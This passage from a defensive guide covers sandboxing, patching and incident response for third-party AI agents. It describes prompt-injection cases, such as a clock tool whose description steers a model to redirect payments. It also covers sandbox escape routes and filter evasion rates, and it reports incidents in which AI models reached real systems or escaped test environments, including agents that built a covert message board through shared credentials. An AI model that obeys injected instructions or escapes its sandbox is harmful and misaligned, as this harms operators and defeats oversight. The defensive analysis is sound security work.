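| Wang and Zheng | Docker container | About 260 ms |

The tests used different machines and programs, so the table doesn't show that gVisor starts faster than Docker. Both sets of researchers were also promoting their own products. Wang and Zheng list about 100 ms for Firecracker. The *Nanvix* figure is much higher, probably because it includes booting Linux, setting up the network and answering a request. Starting from a snapshot, a saved copy of a machine that has already booted, avoids most of that delay. The gVisor figure is a median, and one in a hundred starts took about 1.2 seconds or more.

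Start-up time matters when an agent opens a new sandbox for every command. A coding agent that runs 30 commands a minute would spend about eight seconds of each minute starting Docker containers. The research agent would start once for each supplier and then read web pages for several minutes, so an extra second would make little difference.

Once running, a sandbox usually adds little delay. In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) put five MCP servers into Docker containers, which added roughly 90–430 ms to startup but less than a millisecond, on average, to each later operation. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for healthcare agents, reports that gVisor added 2–5 ms to each new network connection and 20–40% to the time for reading files in sequence. By comparison, a language model's reply took 500–3,000 ms.

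Sandboxing can slow heavy workloads more. In Wang and Zheng's test, the Redis database handled about 76% as many requests in Docker as it did without a sandbox, while in Sandlock it handled about as many as without one. There are no comparable timings for WebAssembly. TanStack's *Code Mode Isolate Drivers* describes its WebAssembly option for running JavaScript as slower than a V8 isolate but gives no figures.

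For most third-party agents, speed is a poor reason to choose weaker isolation. Setting up the sandbox may be a bigger obstacle than speed. Prasakis's respondents complained about installation and about moving files in and out.

### What the policy must specify

Few agents could do anything useful in a sandbox with no permissions, although it would be very safe. Bühler and colleagues used language models to work out which permissions 296 popular MCP servers need, and found that 83.1% need outgoing network access, 74.1% need to read files and 49.3% need to write them. The operator therefore has to specify which files and addresses each agent can use.

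#### Files

*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends making files read-only by default and allowing writes only in named folders. The agent's read access should also be limited, because a server can return a secret file's contents in an ordinary reply. Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows*, which summarises advice from NVIDIA's security testers, adds that an agent's configuration files should stay read-only even if the user approves a change.

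An agent can potentially escape its sandbox through any folder shared with the host. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes a server that escapes its container by writing a script to a shared folder. It also warns operators never to give a container access to the Docker socket, the channel that controls Docker. A program with that access can start a new container with the host's whole disk attached.

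#### Egress control

The safest starting point is to block all outside connections and allow only those the job requires. Filtering by network address alone may be too coarse, because an attacker may control a destination that shares an address with one the agent legitimately uses. A proxy, a program that relays the agent's traffic, can also check the full web address and the type of request. It can do this for encrypted traffic only if the agent accepts a certificate that lets the proxy read its messages. The policy should also restrict DNS lookups, since a program can hide stolen data in the names it looks up.

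#### System calls and resources

Few agents need to load kernel modules, attach disks or inspect other programs' memory, so the operator can block the system calls for these actions. Allowing only the calls an agent makes during normal work exposes less of the kernel but may break the agent after an update.

Limits on memory, processor time, disk space and the number of processes stop one agent from using up the whole machine. Sandlock enforces some of these limits by intercepting system calls, which Wang and Zheng consider adequate for accidental overuse but weaker than cgroups against a determined attacker. Containers that stay within their limits can still slow one another down. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) measured this slowdown in containers competing for the shared kernel's memory and found that Firecracker microVMs avoided it once they were running.

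#### Credentials

It is best to keep credentials outside the sandbox and add them to one request at a time. The research agent would send its database search, without the real token, to a proxy. The proxy would check that the policy allows the search, add the token and forward the request. *Tracekit Box* also keeps credentials outside the sandbox while letting the agent use them, and runs each job in its own Firecracker microVM. An attacker who takes over the agent can make permitted searches until the job ends, but can't copy the token and use it elsewhere later.

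Many servers are designed to hold their own credentials. Bühler and colleagues found that 79.6% of their sample read environment variables, where operators often put API keys. The department could give such a server a dummy key for the proxy to replace. If a service can't work through a proxy, a short-lived token with few rights is the next best option.

### One sandbox per agent or one for the whole workflow

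A single sandbox around all four components would protect the rest of the company and require only one policy. Enclosing everything also makes it harder to leave a helper program outside by mistake, an advantage that *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) attributes to sandboxing an agent as a whole. However, the sandbox would need every permission that any component needs. It would contain the contracts and have access to the web and the email server, so an attacker who exploited the research agent could use all three.

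Separate sandboxes prevent that but take more work. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that IsolateGPT, which isolates third-party apps from one another, added less than 30% overhead on most test queries. Investigators also have to piece together more logs. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of 45 agents on five machines, which produce 45 container logs and five separate sets of kernel records.

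Separation can also fail if the agents share a resource. Cyata's attack worked because a Git server and a file server could reach the same folder. If each server had run in its own sandbox with that folder attached, the attacker's command would still have run, but only with the Git server's permissions. *Airlock* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used shared package-repository credentials to create a message board in July 2026.

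The purchasing department could reasonably use three sandboxes. The research agent needs one because it contains outside code and opens strangers' web pages. The document reader needs another, with no internet access except to its language model, because it opens suppliers' files and can read every contract. The orchestrator and the report writer can share the third, since the department wrote both and neither opens files or pages from outside.

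### A sample policy for the research agent

The values below are invented.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Type of sandbox | Firecracker microVM, started from a clean snapshot for each supplier and deleted after the job |
| Readable files | The agent's program and settings, and the orchestrator's request |
| Writable files | One temporary folder; a program on the host copies a single report of up to 200 KB from there to the shared notes |
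| Network | Only the department's proxy, which allows the model provider, the search service, the company database, 20 news sites and the supplier's own website |
| Web requests | Page downloads only, except for calls to the model, search service and database; no private network addresses |
| System calls | No loading of kernel modules, attaching of disks or tracing of other processes |
| Resources | Two processor cores, 2 GB of memory, 5 GB of disk, 100 processes, 15 minutes |
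| Credentials | None inside; the proxy adds the database token and model key, and allows 50 database searches per job |
| Logs | The proxy records every request outside the sandbox |

A shorter list of allowed websites gives an attacker fewer places to send data, but the agent may miss useful information about the supplier. The department also has to stop the agent from writing directly to the shared notes, which it could do when first installed.

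Suppose the web-page library still has the flaw that lets a page run commands, and a dishonest supplier's website has a page that exploits it. When the agent opens the page, the supplier's command runs inside the microVM.

| What the supplier tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Read the contracts | Stopped, because the files aren't in the sandbox |
| Overwrite the document reader's notes | Stopped, because the host copies out only the research report |
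| Steal the database token | Stopped, because the proxy holds it |
| Search the company database | Allowed, up to 50 times |
| Connect to other office computers | Stopped by the proxy |
| Send data to an unknown server | Stopped by the proxy |
| Send data to the supplier's own website | Possible, by putting it in the address of a page download |
| Keep control after the job | Stopped, because the department deletes the microVM |
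| Write a false report | Allowed |

The supplier could therefore obtain the text of the employee's request and up to 50 search results from the database. The department could reduce this leak by having the proxy download the supplier's pages before the agent starts, then block the website during the job. That wouldn't stop the false report, because the agent is supposed to produce a report.

### False and hostile text passes through

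A sandbox can't check whether a permitted message is true or safe for the next agent to read. Wang and Zheng acknowledge this limitation of Sandlock, which can run the stages of a task in separate sandboxes and connect them. An attacker who controls one stage can still choose what it passes to the next.

Bühler and colleagues tested their container system on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. The containers stopped all the attacks from eight servers, some from one, and none from the other five. They blocked servers that tried to contact an unapproved address or open a forbidden file. They didn't stop a clock tool whose description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments made with a different tool. The clock tool never exceeded its permissions, and the payment tool was allowed to send money.

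#### Checking what comes back

The simplest check is to accept only data in a fixed format. The research agent's report could consist of a company number, a credit rating from a short list of values and the dates of any court cases. A program outside the sandbox would reject anything else. This leaves little room for instructions, but a false credit rating would pass, and the report writer would lose useful detail. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) uses a more flexible version, in which a language model reads a tool's reply and extracts the data the agent needs.

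A filter can also remove hostile instructions from free text. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a filter that gives a second language model the user's task and the tool's output, and asks it to delete any instructions unrelated to the task. Other systems use a detector trained to recognise hostile instructions.

Filters that block a fixed set of attacks often fail when an attacker adapts to them. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports that attacks got past the PIGuard detector 4.92% of the time at first, and 52.46% of the time once the attacker adjusted them in response to the defence. The successful attacks took a median of 4.5 attempts. The paper's defence, also called AttriGuard, checks whether the returned text, rather than the user's request, caused the agent to call a tool. Adaptive attacks succeeded against it 6.56% of the time with a Gemini model and 9.84% with a Llama model, but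 its own developers ran the test.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) compared filters against fixed rules on what an agent may do. In its simulations, marking outside text as untrusted and running a detector cut the success rate of single attacks from 62.8% to 6.6%. A persistent attacker still always succeeded within 25 attempts, though this partly reflects the simulations' assumption that filters weaken with repeated attempts. Strict rules outside the model cut the average harm from such an attacker from 6.69 to 0.23 on a ten-point scale. A simple list of approved tools cut it only to 5.54, presumably because attackers could misuse those tools.

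Another test supports setting rules on agents' actions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) examined Progent, which checks each tool call against a policy. Attacks succeeded about 26% of the time across three applications without Progent, compared with 4.2% for standard attacks and 2.6% for adapted ones when it was used. The adapted attacks used only one handmade template, so a more persistent attacker might do better.

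The most useful rules for the purchasing department therefore apply to the agents that read the research report. The report writer should be able to email only the employee who asked for the briefing, and nothing in the report should cause the orchestrator to fetch a contract. These rules limit the harm hostile instructions can do. To catch false facts, the department needs a second check, such as having an employee verify the credit rating with another source before approving a large order.

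### How isolation has failed in practice

#### Semantic Kernel

Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents, has a plugin that runs Python code in an isolated cloud environment. Helper functions on the host move files in and out. Microsoft (2026) explains that its developers accidentally made the .NET version's download function available to the language model. The model could then choose where on the host to save a file, and the function didn't check the location.

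An attacker could use prompt injection to make the model create a harmful program in the sandbox, then save it in a folder from which Windows starts programs automatically. The program would run on the host the next time the user signed in. The model could do this without breaking the cloud sandbox's isolation because it controlled a function that ran on the host. A related upload function could copy private files from the host into the sandbox.

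Microsoft removed the model's access to the download function and added a check on the file's location. NVD's *CVE-2026-25592* lists versions before 1.71.0 as affected.

#### Activepieces

Activepieces is an open-source program for automating workflows, with several sandbox settings. One runs each custom code step in a V8 isolate, where Activepieces says the code can't read files or other steps' memory. But users can also install "pieces", which are connectors to other services, often written by community members. Adversa AI's *Activepieces Agent Security Risks* reports that these pieces run outside the isolate, with full access to the Node.js runtime and to decrypted credentials. The isolate therefore does little to restrict third-party code, even though it restricts code written by the operator's own staff.

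A stronger setting isolates the whole process in a sandbox, but it requires a container with extensive rights over the host. Activepieces warns operators not to run such a container on the same machine as unrelated work. For a single organisation, its installation guide recommends no sandbox because that is faster. When an earlier release made the unsandboxed setting the default, the developers measured a rise from 3.2 to 14.5 workflows per second. The advice makes sense if the only worry is one customer spying on another, but it doesn't account for the code from many outside authors that a single organisation may install.

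The isolate also had a flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-73083* (2026) records that versions before 0.80.0 loaded a user's code before applying the isolate, so some of that code ran unprotected. Egress control is a separate setting. Activepieces added a protective proxy in April 2026, but its *Changelog* describes the proxy as opt-in.

#### Anthropic's test environments

In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the test environments. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environments connected, so the models could reach the internet without breaking out.

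The first of the four incidents happened in January, and neither company knew about the open connection until a review in July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that checking every path to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

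These models tried to attack systems because that was their task in the tests, and they ran without some of the usual safeguards. An ordinary research agent is much less likely to look for a way out of its sandbox, but an open connection that nobody knows about would be just as useful to an attacker who took over the agent.

### A routine for testing the limits

In all three cases, what the sandbox covered differed from what people thought it covered. The department can look for such differences with harmless tests and dummy data.

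1. **Test each rule in both directions.** The agent should fail to open a dummy contract and succeed in opening its own settings. Wang and Zheng used pairs like this in their ten checks of Sandlock. If the department tested only forbidden actions, a sandbox with a broken network connection would appear to have excellent egress control.
2. **Run the tests from every place where code runs.** This includes plugins, start-up scripts and helper programs as well as the agent itself. A test from a custom code step in Activepieces would have revealed nothing about community pieces.
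3. **List every function that the model can call and where it runs.** A function that runs on the host and accepts a file name or web address from the model needs its own checks, as Semantic Kernel's download function did.
4. **Try every route to the internet.** The tests should use names, numerical addresses, both versions of the internet protocol, DNS lookups and forbidden destinations through the proxy. The department should aim them at a server it controls and look there for arriving traffic, because an error message inside the sandbox doesn't prove that nothing got out.
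5. **Search the sandbox for credentials.** A scanner like Bishop Fox's can do this. It should find only dummy keys.
6. **Record the requests made during a normal job.** *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) describes a logger that captures what MCP servers send to outside services. The department can compare such a log with the policy and remove permissions that the agent never uses.
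7. **Exceed each resource limit.** The host should stop the job while the other agents keep working.

The department should repeat the whole routine after any change to the set-up, as with the admission checklist. A short version of the first and fourth tests can run automatically before every job, and the agent shouldn't start if either fails. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

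It also asks them to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access. That is probably excessive for a supplier search, but sensible for an agent that writes and runs its own code. Anthropic's internal tests also have a monitor that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. The department's proxy could similarly stop a job after several forbidden requests.

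None of these tests will find an unknown flaw in the sandbox software. According to Anthropic, OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed test environment in July 2026 by exploiting one. The department therefore needs to include Firecracker, the proxy and the host's kernel in its inventory and keep them patched, along with the agents they contain.

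## Pinning, patching and replacing agents

If the purchasing department lets its research agent update itself, the agent may install a hostile release minutes after an attacker publishes it. Freezing the agent at a reviewed version avoids that risk but keeps every flaw in that version, including undiscovered ones. The department therefore needs a way to install security fixes quickly without accepting everything else the agent's many suppliers publish.

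### Why a pinned package can still change

A package usually lists the other packages it needs as ranges of acceptable versions. Suppose research agent 2.4.1 requires version 3.1 or later of its web-page library. An installer might choose 3.1.4 on Monday and 3.1.5 on Friday. The code that runs would then change even though the department kept the agent pinned to 2.4.1. The library has ranges of its own, so the same can happen at every level below it.

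Narrow version ranges give little protection. In September 2025, attackers took over one maintainer's npm account and published malicious versions of 18 popular packages. They numbered these versions as small bug-fix releases, which even a narrow range would accept. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* explains that the packages were indirect dependencies of the official MCP TypeScript SDK, so any server built with the SDK was potentially exposed.

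A review at installation can't catch malicious code published later. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a skill's script named a package without pinning its version. The package was harmless or missing at the time of review. The attacker could later publish a malicious version, which the script would install on its next run even though the skill's own files hadn't changed.

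A lock file with hashes prevents this, but only if the program that installs the agent uses it to reject files whose hashes don't match.

### Corelight's tests

James Lagermann of the network security company Corelight found that a pinned MCP server in the company's lab kept changing. Its configuration named one fixed release and nobody edited it, but the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks, according to *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026). Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library and the MCP development kit.

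The lab's coding assistants started their servers with `uvx`, a Python package runner. For one community server, `uvx` ignored the project's lock file and used the declared version ranges, so it chose versions of about 60 packages again each time it rebuilt the server's environment. Most starts reused a cached copy, but the cache still held 19 builds of the same release, or about one every two days. The servers on that workstation made over 1,600 connections a week to 11 management systems, including the firewall, and a hostile package would have had the same access.

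Lagermann then reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendor catalogues and the lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetched dependencies from a public registry, either at every launch or at each installation or image build. Fetching only at installation or build is less serious because the code then stays the same between launches. The sample wasn't random, so this proportion is only a rough guide to MCP servers in general.

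Corelight froze five of the servers by pinning each to a commit (one saved state of the source code), installing it once from a lock file with hashes, starting it directly instead of through `uvx`, and switching off its update checks. Over the next two weeks the assistants started the five servers 457 times, and the installed packages always matched the list from the first day.

Frozen servers also go out of date. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions `uvx` would have fetched that day, and some were security-sensitive. An older package doesn't necessarily have a known flaw, but somebody has to check. Lagermann scans the servers he maintains for vulnerabilities every night and updates an affected server the next morning.

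### Plugin4Shell

Coding agents install plugins from marketplaces, which are catalogues of download locations. Red Hat (2026) warns that anyone who reinstalls an unpinned Claude Code plugin gets whatever is on the repository's default branch at that moment. A marketplace can prevent this by pinning the plugin to a commit hash, a 40-character string computed from the reviewed code.

In September 2026, the security company AIR showed that four widely used coding agents didn't check whether they had received the pinned code. Its *Plugin4Shell* describes an attack by someone who controls a plugin's repository, such as a dishonest author or a thief with a maintainer's password.

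1. The marketplace reviews a plugin and pins it to a commit hash.
2. The attacker creates a branch in the plugin's repository, gives it a name identical to that hash, and puts different code on it.
3. The attacker makes this the repository's default branch.
4. The agent asks Git for the hash. Git finds both a branch and a commit with that name and chooses the branch.
5. The agent installs the attacker's code and reports that it installed the pinned commit.

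Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, had a variant of the flaw. It fetched the correct commit but then referred to it as `FETCH_HEAD`, Git's usual name for whatever it has just fetched. An attacker could give the default branch the same name.

*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the fix as a single line of code that compares the installed commit with the pin and stops if they differ. The vendors' responses varied.

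| Agent | Response | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic confirmed a fix to AIR on 17 June | 2.1.179 |
| OpenAI Codex | OpenAI added a check, which AIR verified on 12 August | 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported by late September | None |
| Gemini CLI | Google is retiring it for most users and won't patch it | None |

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' pages. The Codex change log mentions the new check, but the release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 don't. GitHub's documentation still described pinned plugins as safe from changes to a branch. Digital Matters found no CVE number for the flaw, so an ordinary scan would miss it.

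AIR's headline says the flaw affected millions of agents, but that is the number of agents with the flaw, not the number attacked. GitHub rejects branch names that look like commit hashes, so the first version of the attack needs a plugin hosted outside GitHub. AIR also sells a plugin marketplace and says its customers weren't affected. The flaw is real, since two vendors changed their software to fix it.

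An operator can test for this with a harmless plugin on a host that allows a branch to have the same name as a pin. The operator pins the plugin, adds a branch with that name and different code, makes that branch the repository's default, and checks which code the agent installs. Copying reviewed plugins into a repository the operator controls is a more general protection, because outsiders can't add branches to it.

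### Valid attestations on malicious packages

A provenance attestation is a signed statement of how a package was built. It names the source repository, the build service and the workflow (the automated steps that build and publish the package). In May 2026, attackers published malicious packages with valid attestations. Researchers named the campaign Mini Shai-Hulud after earlier self-spreading attacks on npm.

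The first packages came from TanStack, an open-source project that publishes JavaScript libraries. SLSA (2026), the project behind a widely used standard for build security, describes three steps.

1. One of TanStack's automated checks ran code from outside contributors with the main repository's privileges. The attacker submitted malicious code to it.
2. The code planted altered files in a cache that the release workflow also used.
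3. When the release workflow loaded those files, they read a short-lived identity token from the build machine's memory and used it to sign and publish packages on npm.

*Postmortem* (Linsley, 2026) reports that the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on 11 May. The attack then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. The TanStack attestations named the correct repository and workflow, because the malicious packages had come from them. The packages would therefore have passed even a strict check that accepted only TanStack's usual build service.

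Reports differ on how strong these attestations were. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* reports that StepSecurity, whose researcher spotted the packages, said the attestations met Level 3 of the SLSA standard. SLSA puts npm's built-in attestations at Level 2. SLSA has an interest in defending its standard, but its reasoning is convincing, because Level 3 forbids one build from altering another's cache or reaching the signing key. StepSecurity and SLSA agree that an attestation can be genuine even if the package is malicious.

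| Check | What it proves | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Hash in a lock file | This is the file the operator recorded | That the file was safe when the operator recorded it |
| Publisher's signature | Someone with access to the signing key signed the file | That the signer was the rightful owner |
| Provenance attestation | Which repository and workflow produced the file | That no hostile code ran during the build |
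| Independent rebuild | The published source code produces the same file | That the source code is safe |

These checks are worth having, although none of them reveals an honest mistake in the code. An attestation exposes an impostor who publishes a similar package from another repository. An independent rebuild would probably have exposed the malicious TanStack packages, because another organisation's build machine would not have used the poisoned cache. SLSA notes that both workflow runs that published malicious packages ended with the status "failure". An alert for packages published by failed runs could have shortened the attack by hours.

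### Docker's reviewed pins

Docker combines pinning with regular updates in its catalogue of MCP servers. It pins each local server it builds to a specific Git commit rather than a version tag, because a project's owner can delete a tag and recreate it for different code (Docker, 2025).

Every night a program looks for newer commits in each server's source repository. For each server that has one, it opens a separate request to move the pin. Two AI agents, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, review the changes and label the risk. A critical finding blocks the update, and a person makes the final decision.

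The code under review could contain instructions meant to manipulate the reviewing agents, so Docker runs the agents in containers, where they can read a temporary copy of the code but can't change it, reach the internet directly or see any credentials. Docker keeps only two files from each review, a report and a list of labels.

This handles the conflict between freezing and updating well, because the code stays fixed between reviews and no maintainer has to remember to look for updates. Its weak point is the quality of the reviews. In December 2025 Docker reported that the agents had found logic errors with security implications and no malicious code, but gave no figure for what they missed. People were still reading the reports, although Docker planned to approve most updates automatically.

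The pin also covers the server's own source code, but Docker sets the versions of its dependencies only when it builds the container image. A rebuild from the same commit could contain different packages if the build doesn't use a lock file. An operator should pin the image by its own hash and avoid the label "latest", which moves to each new image.

The purchasing department can do the same on a small scale with an internal registry. Bishop Fox recommends keeping reviewed commits in the registry and doing a new review before anyone changes a pinned commit. The department would configure its machines to install agents and plugins only from that registry.

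### Comparing update policies

The main drawback of a slow update policy is the delay between the release of a fix and its installation. The figures below assume that fixes appear at random times and that ten a year are relevant to the research agent. "Automatic" means the agent reinstalls the newest packages once a day. The nightly scan runs at midnight, and an employee installs the fix at 08:00.

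| Policy | Average wait | Longest wait | Total for ten fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 0.5 days | 1 day | 5 days |
| Nightly scan, fix next morning | 0.8 days | 1.3 days | 8 days |
| Seven-day delay for every release, with daily checks | 7.5 days | 8 days | 75 days |
| Quarterly | 46 days | 91 days | 456 days |

(If two flaws are open on the same day, the last column counts that day twice.)

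#### How quickly attackers use new flaws

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 flaws that the company added to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. For each one, it compared the publication date of the CVE record with the earliest evidence of an attack.

| First known attack | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 116 | 23.4% |
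| 1–31 days later | 75 | 15.2% |
| 32–365 days later | 156 | 31.5% |
| More than a year later | 148 | 29.9% |

Updating quickly would have done little against the first group, which is the main reason to use a sandbox as well. A nightly scan would have been in time for nearly all the rest, if a fix was available when the record appeared. A seven-day delay would have been too late for some of the 75 flaws in the second group. If attackers first use a flaw t days after publication, the chance that a quarterly update comes too late is (91 − t) ÷ 91, which is 89% at 10 days and 34% at 60 days. An operator who never updated an agent would eventually be exposed to all four groups.

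These figures cover only exploited flaws in all kinds of software. The share of these flaws attacked on or before the day they were published has fallen from 28.9% in 2025, but VulnCheck found that the median time from publication to a known attack was getting shorter.

Attackers can exploit a flaw in an agent framework before a nightly scan leads to a fix. Langflow, an open-source program for building agent workflows, had a flaw that let anyone who could reach it run code without logging in. SecurityWeek's *Critical Langflow Vulnerability Exploited Hours After Public Disclosure* reports that Langflow's developers released a fix, version 1.8.1, on 17 March 2026. SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026) reports that the first attack on Sysdig's decoy servers came within 20 hours, and that an attacker had stolen data from one shortly before 25 hours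 had passed. Under the nightly policy, operators wait 8 to 32 hours to install a fix, so about half would have installed it after the first attack. Any system exposed to the public internet needs an alert that someone acts on at night.

#### The risk of installing a hostile release

Automatic updates install fixes soonest, but they expose an operator most to hijacked packages. If a hostile release stays on the registry for three hours, a machine that reinstalls its packages once a day has a 3 in 24 chance of fetching it, or 12.5%. If 20 machines do this at independent times, the chance that at least one fetches it is 1 − 0.875²⁰, or about 93%.

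A waiting period would have easily stopped the TanStack packages, since the StepSecurity researcher reported them within 20 minutes. Waiting periods depend on somebody else examining new releases in the meantime. Security companies scan registries without running the packages in their own workflows, so waiting periods can work even if most operators use them. They offer little protection against a backdoor that nobody notices for months.

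Projects that delay automatic updates after a new release usually wait seven days. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects using Dependabot, GitHub's tool for automatic updates, had adopted its waiting period. Almost all the configurations that retained the waiting period specified a general delay, and 64.3% of those delays were seven days. Fewer than one in ten specified different delays for large and small updates. The study covers what projects chose, so it doesn't show that seven days is better than three or fourteen. The package managers npm, pnpm, Yarn, Bun and uv now offer waiting periods too.

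Operators who update quarterly install releases less often, but those releases can still be brand new when installed. An operator who takes the newest version of everything on 1 January could get a package that an attacker published that morning.

#### A combined policy

Under the best policy, the purchasing department installs security fixes sooner than other updates. It freezes the research agent with a lock file, scans the list every night, and installs fixes for known flaws the next morning. It holds other updates for seven days and installs them in a monthly batch. Without these monthly updates, the agent could fall two years behind and may then need dozens of other changes before the department can install an urgent fix.

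An attacker could label a hostile release as a security fix to avoid the seven-day delay. The department should therefore check that the version number matches the one in the CVE record or the maintainers' notice, and change only the affected package and any others the fix requires. If the scan selects the exact version and hash at midnight, even an urgent fix will have been public for at least eight hours before anyone installs it.

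For a flaw in a library, the department's own speed may matter less than the vendor's. If the vendor takes 14 days to release a research agent with the corrected library, the average wait under the nightly policy is 14.8 days, and automatic updates would shorten it by only about eight hours. The department would gain far more from a vendor that releases fixes within two days, or from pausing the agent until the fix is installed.

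### Responding to a new flaw

Suppose a CVE record for the research agent's web-page library appears at 18:00 on a Monday. It describes a flaw that lets a web page run commands. The library's maintainers have released a corrected version, but the vendor hasn't yet released a corrected agent.

#### Finding and isolating the agent

The midnight scan finds the library in the SBOM linked to the department's AIBOM. At 08:00 on Tuesday, an employee confirms that the installed version is affected and searches the same records for other agents that contain the library. Older copies of the list show that the department has been running the affected version for 60 days.

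The web reader uses the library on almost every search, so the department doesn't wait for a fuller assessment. At 08:15 it stops the orchestrator from sending the web reader new jobs and blocks the web reader's traffic at the proxy. If a job is running, the employee saves a copy of its sandbox before shutting it down, because the sandbox policy would otherwise delete the evidence. The other three components keep working, and employees search for suppliers by hand.

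#### Replacing credentials

After isolating the agent, the department cancels the database token and the language model key and issues new ones. If it issued them earlier, an intruder who was still inside might be able to use them too. Both credentials should have been in the proxy, out of the agent's reach, but the department may be wrong about where copies exist, and replacing them takes only a few minutes. The department also checks whether anyone used the old credentials to create accounts or keys, which would still work after the replacement.

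A single missed credential can undo this work, as Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) describes. A malicious TanStack package ran on the monitoring software company's build machines at 19:21 UTC on 11 May, one minute after the attacker began publishing. Grafana Labs replaced the credentials it believed had leaked but missed one. On 14 May an intruder used it to start copying the company's code repositories, and later demanded a ransom. Grafana Labs refused to pay, and its investigation found no unauthorised access to customers' production systems.

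After confirming the break-in on 16 May, the company suspended all its GitHub applications that evening. The company took until late the next day to replace or suspend every credential the intruder might have reached. An operator should likewise start with a list of every credential the component could have read, whether or not there is evidence of a leak. The list is short for the research agent because the department recorded its credentials in advance.

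#### Patching or replacing the agent

The department asks the vendor for a release date. If the date is close, it waits and keeps searching by hand. Otherwise it may be able to install the corrected library itself, if the agent's licence and design allow it, or switch off the web reader and use the agent only to search the database.

When version 2.4.2 arrives, the department checks its hash and scans it to confirm that it contains the new library. The department then repeats the admission checklist and the sandbox tests, because an update can restore an insecure default or add a tool. The first few jobs use suppliers whose records the employees already know. If the new version fails, the department returns to searching by hand, because reinstalling 2.4.1 would bring back the flaw.

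#### Checking what other agents received

Installing the fix doesn't correct anything the agent wrote earlier. If it handles 12 suppliers a day, it has written about 720 reports with the affected version. The data links in the agent's profile show that those reports went into the shared notes, then into the report writer's briefings, and then to the employees who placed orders.

The department can't recheck 720 reports in a day, so it needs an order.

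1. Reports written after the flaw became public at 18:00 on Monday.
2. Reports from jobs in which the proxy recorded something unusual, such as a forbidden address or far more database searches than normal.
3. Reports behind large orders that the department can still cancel.
4. A random sample of the rest.

Older reports aren't necessarily safe, because VulnCheck found that almost a quarter of exploited flaws were attacked on or before the day they were published. The employee moves suspect notes out of the shared folder so that no agent can read them, but keeps them as evidence. Once the corrected agent is working, it can search for the same suppliers again, and a program can list the differences. A person has to check each difference, because a changed credit rating might just be new information.

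The department also searches the notes and messages for instructions addressed to other agents. If it finds one, it treats the agents that read the instruction as compromised too and replaces their credentials.

#### Updating the list

The last step is to record the new version, its hash, its SBOM and the new token's expiry date in the agent's profile. The old entry stays in the archive with the dates when the agent was vulnerable. The department will need those dates if someone later discovers that attackers used the flaw earlier than anyone thought.

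If the component turns out to be malicious, the procedure is nearly the same, except that the department would remove it altogether and rebuild any machine where it had run outside a sandbox.

### When no patch will come

Waiting for a patch is pointless when the maintainers have abandoned the software, as with the archived servers in the MCPhantom research, or when the vendor has decided not to fix the flaw, as with Gemini CLI. The department then has four choices.

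| Choice | When it makes sense | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the affected function | The workflow can manage without it | Lost features |
| Replace the component | A maintained alternative exists | A new review, new tests and perhaps changes to other agents |
| Correct the code in-house | The source code is available and the fix is small | The department becomes the maintainer |
| Contain it and keep using it | A replacement will take time, and the sandbox blocks the attack | The flaw remains, and later flaws will too |

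Replacement is usually best for an abandoned component, because nobody will fix the next flaw either. If the department patches the component itself, even with a fix as small as the one for Plugin4Shell, it also has to follow every later flaw in the code and its dependencies. That is a lot of work when somebody else maintains a substitute.

Containment needs an end date. The department might allow 30 days, make an employee responsible for finding a replacement, and switch the component off on the last day even if nobody has found one. It should also test that the sandbox blocks this particular attack, because a rule against unknown web addresses does nothing about a flaw that lets an attacker write false notes.

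Replacing an agent is easier if the department has kept the connection to it simple. If the orchestrator sends a supplier's name and receives a report in a fixed format, a different research agent can take over without changes to the other three components. If the agents exchange free text and share memory, the department may discover only after the replacement that the report writer relied on some particular behaviour of the old agent.

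The department also has to make the old component hard to bring back, so it cancels the component's credentials, deletes its entries from configuration files, clears cached copies and removes it from the internal registry. Otherwise a package runner could download it again, or a coding agent could reinstall it from memory. The list should keep the component's name, marked as retired, so that the nightly comparison raises an alert if it reappears.

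## Agents hosted by a supplier and what the supplier must disclose

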